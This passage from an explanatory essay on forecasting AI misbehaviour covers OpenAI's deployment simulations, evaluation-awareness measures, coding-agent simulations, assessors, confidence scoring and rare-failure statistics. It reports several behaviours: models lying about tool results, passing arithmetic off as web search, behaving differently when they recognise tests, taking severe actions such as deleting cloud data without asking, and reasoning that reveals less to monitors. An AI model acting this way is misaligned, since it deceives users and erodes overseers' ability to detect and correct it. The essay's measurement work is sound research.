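| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
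| Total | | | | +64.6 |

The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation came within 5 per cent of it. To check the score difference, let *f* be the forecast, *b* the baseline and *o* the outcome, all as proportions:

difference = −[o ln(f/b) + (1 − o) ln((1 − f)/(1 − b))]

With f = 0.001982, b = 0.00065 and o = 0.002068:

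- o ln(f/b) = 0.002068 × 1.1149 = 0.002306
- (1 − o) ln((1 − f)/(1 − b)) = 0.997932 × (−0.001334) = −0.001331
- difference = −(0.002306 − 0.001331) = −0.000975

That is about −97 per 100,000 replies, which matches the table. The simulation's score improves because it gave more probability to the lies that occurred, and this outweighs the smaller penalty for giving slightly less to the honest replies.

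The result for fabricated facts almost exactly cancels this success. Without that category, the total would have changed from +64.6 to −35.0, putting the simulation ahead of GPT-5.2's rates. Leaving out lying about tools instead would have raised the total to +162.0. Dropping a category after seeing its result would be wrong, and even without fabricated facts the simulation's lead would be well within chance (p would be about 0.4). But the total depends so heavily on two of the 20 forecasts that it gives little information about the other 18.

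Common behaviours dominate because the log score penalises an error of a given factor roughly in proportion to how often the behaviour occurs. The simulation forecast extremism at less than a third of its true rate and lost about 2.5 points compared with a perfect forecast. It forecast fabricated facts at about two-fifths of their true rate, a smaller relative error, but lost about 105 points. The 11 categories of disallowed content, from harassment to sexual content involving minors, account for only 7 per cent of the total absolute difference in the table.

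OpenAI also has doubts about how well it can measure fabricated facts. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later model, it says its grader for this category is less precise than it would like. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it suspects that removing personal details from conversations creates false positives, possibly more for one model than for another. Either problem could have affected the category that decided the comparison.

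Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. Judged by the factor by which each forecast missed, the simulation was more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. The result for the 11 categories overstates the simulation's advantage, because a forecast of no change was bound to do badly on them.

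### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its web browser and passes it off as a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate was a better forecast, too low by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. Calculator hacking depends on a tool, and they think the error arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the working product closely enough.

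The same behaviour also provides the researchers' best evidence that the audit works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and they found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This retrospective test covered only one, fairly common behaviour, so it shows that the audit can find a new behaviour but not how much it misses.

### Environment error and input error

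To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own period of use. The inputs were then right, and any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment, apart from random variation. They call this environment error. Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations isolates the effect of having the wrong inputs. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

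forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ rerun rate) × (rerun rate ÷ actual rate)

The "rerun rate" is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations. The two errors partly cancel when one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Environment error caused most of the largest misses. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. They also think using only the most recent conversations, instead of a long historical sample, might reduce input error.

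A steady environment error would explain why the simulation did worse on behaviours that hardly changed. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0, while for GPT-5.4 the simulated rate was 36.5 and the real rate was 63.4. The simulated rates were too low both times, whereas GPT-5.2's real rate contained no simulation error.

One remedy is to multiply the old model's real rate by the relative change in the simulation. For harassment this gives 56.0 × 36.5 ÷ 37.6, or 54 per 100,000, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast was. Over the nine categories with published figures, the typical error (the geometric mean) is a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged. The improvement is small and was calculated after the outcomes were known, so a developer would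 need to register a forecast made this way for a future model to test the method.

### Whether the conversations looked like tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make forecasts based on tests too optimistic. Williams and colleagues therefore measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. The detector described earlier classified whether each record came from a test. One monitor flagged reasoning stating that the model was being tested for alignment, and another flagged "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee the model.

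| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

Most of the conventional tests were easy to recognise as tests. Some looked like exams, and others asked for a file with a name like "solution.py". The simulated conversations began as real ones, so they had few such signs.

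On every measure, the simulation was much closer to real use than the alignment tests were, but it was not identical. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in about 20 of 300,000 simulated replies and about 50 of 300,000 real ones, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. The first measure is also based on whether a conversation looks like a *test*, and a simulation can avoid that more easily than it can avoid looking simulated. A model with information that developers replay old conversations might start to look for other clues.

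### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it acts on things outside the conversation. In one task, it may read files in a repository, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times. Researchers often can't restore everything it used to its original state. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems is dangerous because it could cause the damage that the researchers want to forecast.

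Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The original work came from GPT-5.4, the new model was GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. To keep its answers realistic, they gave it four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that it could return the same answer to the same command
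- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

The researchers then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to each task and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart.

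That figure comes from a language model acting as the judge. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn. In later work with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings won about 42 per cent of the time, so a newer judge could find differences in the newer simulations.

A better check of the simulation is to reproduce known rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, OpenAI says the simulated misbehaviour rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This supports the simulator but does not test input error, because the tasks were those GPT-5.4 had actually been given.

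### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private records, so the study also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the researchers regenerated the final reply in 100,000 random conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The private data also gave better log scores (p = 0.00014). The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

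An outsider could therefore get a rough idea of which behaviours are common, but would often be wrong about which model is better. Williams and colleagues also warn that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its users were talking to ChatGPT. They encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. OpenAI could help outsiders by routinely publishing each model's measured rates. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gave an average error of about 1.8 (again a geometric mean).

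### What the audit could detect

The third hypothesis held. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. How reassuring this is depends on the audit's detection threshold, which the researchers calculated to be 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5 per cent. If there were at most ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be no more than 5 per cent.

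The weak point is the assumption that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears ten times. If it took 50 cases to recognise a new pattern, the threshold would be more than three times as high. Even a threshold of 3 per 100,000 could allow a lot of harm in a popular product. If a chatbot gave 100 million replies a day, a new behaviour just below that threshold could occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

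Known behaviours are somewhat easier to detect because the graders have something specific to look for, but OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure any behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, so developers need other methods to estimate such rare events.

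### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had less success checking them. In April 2026 it forecast rates of disallowed content and deception for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, and called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's actual rates infeasible. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future.

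In April, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July it forecast a rate of 8.6 for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no significant difference from a new simulation of GPT-5.5. The sixfold drop therefore probably came mostly from changes in the measurement or the conversations, not from a better model. A developer can improve its simulator and still score its old forecasts if it keeps the old graders and sampling rules running until the scoring is done.

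The July forecasts are more careful in one respect, because OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5 so that errors common to both would cancel. It expected GPT-5.6 Sol to show about 40 per cent more sexual content, about 40 per cent fewer bad replies on mental health, 10 per cent less concealed uncertainty and about 30 per cent less misrepresentation of finished work. It counted a change as significant if p was below 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories. With 20 categories, that rule could produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed, so one or two of these four changes may be noise.

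OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be explained by chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is weak reassurance because the earlier simulation badly underestimated the same behaviour.

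OpenAI did roughly compare its forecast for coding agents inside the company with what happened. Its simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions at severity level 3, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI gave no figures for that increase, so nobody outside the company can score the forecast.

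The safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, contain no forecasts for ChatGPT and no scores for the July forecasts. They include a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to explain by chance.

It is less clear that Astra would behave as well outside the simulation. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. A mixture of models produced the original work, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than an unrealistic simulation. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags, but this check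 would miss cases where a model recognised the test without saying so.

The graders for misaligned behaviour also depend on written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, one of the study's main contributors, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring written reasoning currently had no good substitute.

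## Other predictions of AI behaviour and how they scored

Deployment simulation, the method behind OpenAI's forecasts, needs private conversations and gives one rate for each behaviour. Other researchers have used the features of a task, the model's stated confidence, expert opinion or the numbers inside the model to predict what a model will do. Most predict whether the model will answer correctly, which is easier to score than whether it will behave well because test questions usually come with an answer key.

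### Predicting success on a single task

Researchers use the name *assessor* for a program that estimates, before a language model attempts a task, how likely the model is to succeed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built one called ADeLe from descriptions of what each task demands. It works like this:

1. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics. Most cover abilities such as logical reasoning or fields of knowledge such as natural science, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. Each rubric describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more.
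2. A language model rates each task on every rubric. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved in her absence may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.
3. The model under study attempts 16,108 questions from 63 kinds of task.
4. A statistical model learns from the results how success depends on the ratings and on how easily someone could guess the answer.
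5. For a new task, the language model supplies the ratings and the assessor turns them into a probability.

The ratings also help to explain failures. If a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models. Their assessor predicted success better than assessors based on a numerical summary of the question's text or on a fine-tuned language model, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, reported that the assessor was about 88 per cent accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure means little without the base rate, as with Finley's tornado forecasts. *Scales++* (2025) later used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

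*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to compare assessors. It includes the results of 41 language models on 11,383 exam-style questions. It also includes the results of 38 of those models on 5,761 reasoning problems, which test whether an assessor copes with unfamiliar material. An assessor may use the model's internal activity as the model reads the question, but not the model's answer.

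They score the probabilities with the Brier score and with a skill score whose baseline is the model's average success rate. In their example, system A answers 66 per cent of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B answers 50 per cent correctly, but its assessor scores 0.029. By the skill formula given earlier, A's assessor improves on the base rate by about 41 per cent and B's by about 88 per cent. Someone who can send doubtful questions to a person might prefer system B.

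Predictability alone would be a poor goal, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore rank each pair of model and assessor by the share of tasks a user could accept while keeping the error rate below 5, 10 or 20 per cent.

An assessor could supply the resolution that a single rate lacks, for example by identifying which coding-agent sessions users should supervise. So far, these assessors predict whether a model will answer correctly, although both groups suggest extending them to safety. The obstacle is a shortage of examples. GPT-5.4 showed calculator hacking in 35 of every 100,000 replies, so a random sample as large as ADeLe's question set would contain only about six cases for training an assessor. Developers could collect more by using difficult prompts, but they would then have to adjust the assessor's probabilities to match ordinary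 use.

### Scoring a model's confidence

A language model can also state how confident it is in an answer. Most tests give it no reason to do so honestly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary marking rewards guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". OpenAI illustrated this with a test of factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
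|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By percentage correct, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target, *t*, in the test instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. That is 1 point for a target of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. If the model believes it has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

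q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a 50 per cent target, GPT-5 thinking mini would score −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, based on the figures above, though neither model was told of a penalty when it took the test. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, applies the same one-point penalty. Only three models scored above zero in the launch results.

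A single target shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Suppose an evaluator asked the same question at every target, multiplied the points by 1 − t and averaged them. If the model answered whenever the target was below its confidence *p*, the result would be:

yp − p²/2 = ½[y − (p − y)²]

Here *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over many questions, the average is the share of correct answers minus the Brier score, all divided by two. Confidence targets are therefore a way to apply a proper score to a model that only answers or declines.

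### Training with proper scores

Developers can also use a proper score as the reward in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. They measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right when it stated similar confidence. On questions that require facts from several articles, the error was 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 after training with the combined reward, with hardly any change in accuracy.

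The choice of score matters here for a reason that does not arise in weather forecasting, which is that the model controls the event as well as the forecast. With an honest confidence of *q*, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q², so it always gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the log score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward would be:

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

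This is negative whenever *q* is below about 65 per cent. A model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores exactly zero.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scores as rewards. Their models forecast news events, which the model could not influence, so the log score was safe to use. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965. Some of the results were:

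| Reward used in training | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Score with most weight near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The events occurred in 28.5 per cent of the test questions, so always forecasting that rate would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Against this baseline, training with the Brier score raised the model's skill from about 9 to 19 per cent. All the rewards favour honesty equally in theory, but training with the one that concentrates on probabilities near 50 per cent barely improved calibration. Most comparisons rest on a single training run for each reward, and some trained models wrote much longer answers than others, so the choice of reward may not explain all of the difference.

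Turtel and colleagues also limited forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent to keep the calculations stable. Training with this limit does not reward a model for distinguishing a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. Fifteen of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI counted in GPT-5.4 occurred in fewer than one reply in 1,000.

### Can a model predict its own conduct?

A model may be well calibrated about its answers without being able to forecast its conduct. Suppose a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison and is 95 per cent confident that they are accurate. If such answers are accurate 95 per cent of the time, its confidence is calibrated, but this does not measure how often it will give such instructions or whether it should. To forecast how often, the model would have to know both how it responds to such requests and what people will ask. A benchmark that scores confidence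 in answers, or in predictions of world events, tests neither.

Kadavath and others (2022), cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question before they attempted it. The estimates were satisfactory on familiar kinds of question but worse on new ones.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own replies other than correctness, such as whether the second letter would be a vowel, and compared the predictions with the replies. After training on this task, Llama 70B predicted just under half of its own responses correctly. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted just under a third. This suggests that Llama had some information about itself that the records did not supply. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

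In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices or write insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. The models then tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking or their code as insecure. These behaviours are closer to misconduct, but a general self-description can't be scored as a forecast. To get a forecast that can be scored, a developer would have to ask the model how often it will, say, invent a tool's result in its next 100,000 replies, and then count the cases. The developer should also give another model the same information and ask it the same question about the first model, to test whether the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does.

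### Weighting experts by their record

People are not obviously better at predicting language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an experiment by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than random guessing at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly. Some people may still be much better than others, and a developer who consults several experts has to decide how much weight to give each.

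Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear safety and other risks, developed a method that weights experts by their performance. The analyst asks each expert *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives three values, which the expert judges to have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of being above the true value. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the ranges 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

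Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the shares observed over N seed questions. The analyst calculates:

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a value of D at least as large as theirs. The analyst approximates this probability using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. To get the expert's weight, the analyst multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

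Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The true values fall into the first expert's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a D of 0.9 and a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's ranges are much too narrow. The true values fall into them 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, which gives a D of 15 and a calibration score of about 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the first expert would receive more than 99 per cent of the weight.

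With enough seed questions, experts get the highest expected weight by stating what they believe, so the method shares the main advantage of a proper score. With ten, luck still affects the weights. The seed questions also have to resemble the question of interest. Good seeds for forecasting a new model's misbehaviour would be unpublished misbehaviour rates for earlier models, and a developer such as OpenAI has many of these.

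The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. Four of the questions concerned AI progress, three about scores on test suites and one about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and the AI specialists 24.6 per cent. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent, which correspond to log scores of 3.8 and 2.5, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.7.

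Both groups therefore badly underestimated AI progress, and the people with the better general record did worse. Four related questions are limited evidence, however, because one mistaken belief about the speed of progress could explain all the errors.

In a later study by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), most experts thought that no AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match the virologists. Testing settled the forecast about ability, but the risk estimates have not been scored, and will be hard to score because such epidemics are so rare.

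### A formula from physics

In October 2026 the journal *Patterns* published a formula by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University. They say it can predict when a chatbot will turn from good answers to harmful ones (Live Science, *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*). According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models from three developers.

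Language models represent text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, tends to be larger when they point in similar directions. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, take the average vector of six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and call it B. They do the same for six undesirable phrases, such as "The Earth is flat", and call it D. If the conversation so far consists of pieces with vectors Pᵢ, the number of desirable pieces of output before the first undesirable one is:

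n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The result is rounded up, and negative values count as zero when the denominator is positive. When the denominator is negative, the model can keep producing desirable output indefinitely.

Their two-dimensional illustration uses T = 1, B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and a neutral question A = (0.4, −0.3). The conversation contains A twice and some other content, C, twice. When C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula gives 0.14, so the output should turn bad after one good piece. When C = (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives 3.3, so the output should turn bad after four good pieces.

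Europa Press reports that the same questions produced only undesirable answers in one order and only acceptable answers in another. The sum above does not depend on the order of its pieces, so the order of the questions can affect it only because the chatbot's earlier replies become part of the conversation.

In February 2026 Johnson and Huo reported tests on six small models, including GPT-2 from 2019. They asked each model three loaded questions and used a formula to predict whether the output would turn bad immediately or after a delay. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13.

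Even this comparison overstates the formula's accuracy. Johnson and Huo make the prediction after the model has produced its first token, a word or part of a word. They predict immediate tipping if the vector for the text so far is then at least as close to D as to B, measured by the dot product. They use the same comparison after each token to decide when tipping occurred, so a prediction of immediate tipping is correct by definition. This guaranteed success in the 13 immediate cases, so only the other five tested the formula, which got three of them right.

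As a separate check, Anthropic's Claude read the outputs and classified each sentence as good or bad, where "bad" included wrong, irrelevant and garbled sentences. In 16 of the 18 cases, its labels matched the vectors on whether bad output appeared. But small models without safety training often ramble, and the two exceptions seem to have been the only outputs without a bad sentence, so someone who always predicted a bad sentence would also have been right 16 times.

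Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a model with 12 billion parameters and predicted 19 of 21 cases correctly. Without two cases near the boundary, the score was 18 of 19, which matches the figure in the news reports. They compared the 19 correct predictions with the half expected from guessing, but always predicting "immediately" would have scored higher than guessing. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, repeat the 19 of 21 and acknowledge that one outcome was more common than the other and that the cases were not independent.

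The researchers could not calculate the vectors inside commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, so for those they compared general features of the formula with published studies. One of these studies found harmful content in 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT replies to risky prompts. The formula is compatible with that figure but did not predict it.

#### Was there a forecast in advance?

Johnson and Huo say they made a time-stamped prediction eleven months before Stanford researchers released a collection of conversations between chatbots and people they had harmed. They predicted that the share of earlier undesirable content would matter more than the conversation's length, that an undesirable message from the user would trigger more undesirable content, and that undesirable replies would then tend to continue.

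They cite Johnson and Huo (2025), *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, for this. The paper's main text derives a formula for a single attention head, one small component of a language model, and works through one numerical example in which the output turns bad at step 10. It contains none of the three predictions about conversations and gives no probability for any event.

The Stanford data agree with the predictions. Across 207,443 chatbot replies, the odds of an undesirable reply were higher when a larger share of the earlier content was undesirable (an odds ratio of 4.7), while the length of the conversation made no significant difference. But the analysis used labels on the messages, not the vectors in the formula, and the conversations came from only 19 people, all of whom had reported psychological harm. It mainly shows that undesirable replies tend to follow earlier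 undesirable content. Meteorologists would call this persistence and use it as the baseline for judging the formula.

Johnson and Huo could easily arrange a fair test by registering the phrases and the formula's predictions for a current open model, having people judge the replies, and comparing the formula's score with those of two baselines, "always immediate" and "same as the last reply".

### The approaches compared

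Only deployment simulation has been scored on how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, which may be partly why its results look less impressive than the others'.

| Approach | Who or what forecasts | What is scored | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level assessor (Zhou and colleagues) | A statistical model | Success on one task | Assessors using text summaries or fine-tuned models | Better, especially on new tasks |
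| Stated confidence (Damani and colleagues) | The model itself | Whether its answer is correct | Ordinary training | Calibration error of 0.03 against 0.37 |
| Self-prediction (Binder and colleagues) | The model itself | Features of its short replies | Another model trained on its behaviour | Just under half right against just under a third |
| Expert judgement (2022 tournament) | Superforecasters and AI specialists | Four measures of AI progress | None; the two groups compared | Average probability of 9.7% and 24.6% for what happened |
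| Physics formula (Johnson and Huo) | A formula using the model's vectors | Immediate or delayed bad output | Always "immediate" | 16 of 18 against 13 of 18 |
| Deployment simulation (OpenAI) | The developer | Rates of 20 misbehaviours in use | The previous model's rates | No clear improvement |

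## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

All the forecasts scored so far concern events that happen often enough to count, but the failures people fear most may never appear in a developer's records. An agent that wrecks a hospital's computer network, or a chatbot that helps somebody make a weapon, could do enormous harm even if it failed only once in a hundred million uses. At that rate, the first ten million uses would probably include no failures, and the same is true of a rate ten times lower. If two developers forecast these two rates, nobody could tell from such a record which of them was right, whatever score they used. This is the most serious objection to assuring AI by forecast verification, and nobody has fully answered it.

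### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each of *n* independent tests with probability *p*. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A million tests without a failure are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3 per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Jeffreys smoothing, described earlier, would give a rate of 0.5 per million for the same results, or 500 failures. The true number might be zero, but a million tests are far too few to show that.

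Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate." They mention an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 900 runs.

The limit on the failure rate also applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Testing a model on a million conversations about homework without seeing a failure doesn't establish any limit on how often it will fail in conversations about explosives.

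### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for a critical system in a civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

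Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

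Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs, generously assuming that every fix would keep reducing the failure rate by the same factor. Finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The most frequent bugs appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less.

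AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and don't have to wait for real users. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second would take only 16 days to test to their standard. A large developer could easily test three million replies, enough to show that a failure is rarer than one in a million. Testing three billion would be much harder, partly because something has to judge every reply. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 2,000 would produce half a million false flags for every billion replies.

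Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no view about the failure rate, and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

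The alternative is to start with good reasons for confidence, such as the developer's past successes. Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps less than people often assume. If all of a developer's earlier systems met the required standard, an assessor with no other information can apply Laplace smoothing to that record. Ten successes out of ten then leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short. Even this is probably too optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in important ways. AI models change a great deal between releases, and few have a long enough record to show that they met such a standard.

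A repair can also introduce a worse fault, so engineers need fresh evidence after each repair. An AI developer who retrains a model whenever it fails has the same difficulty.

### The conservative Bayesian reply

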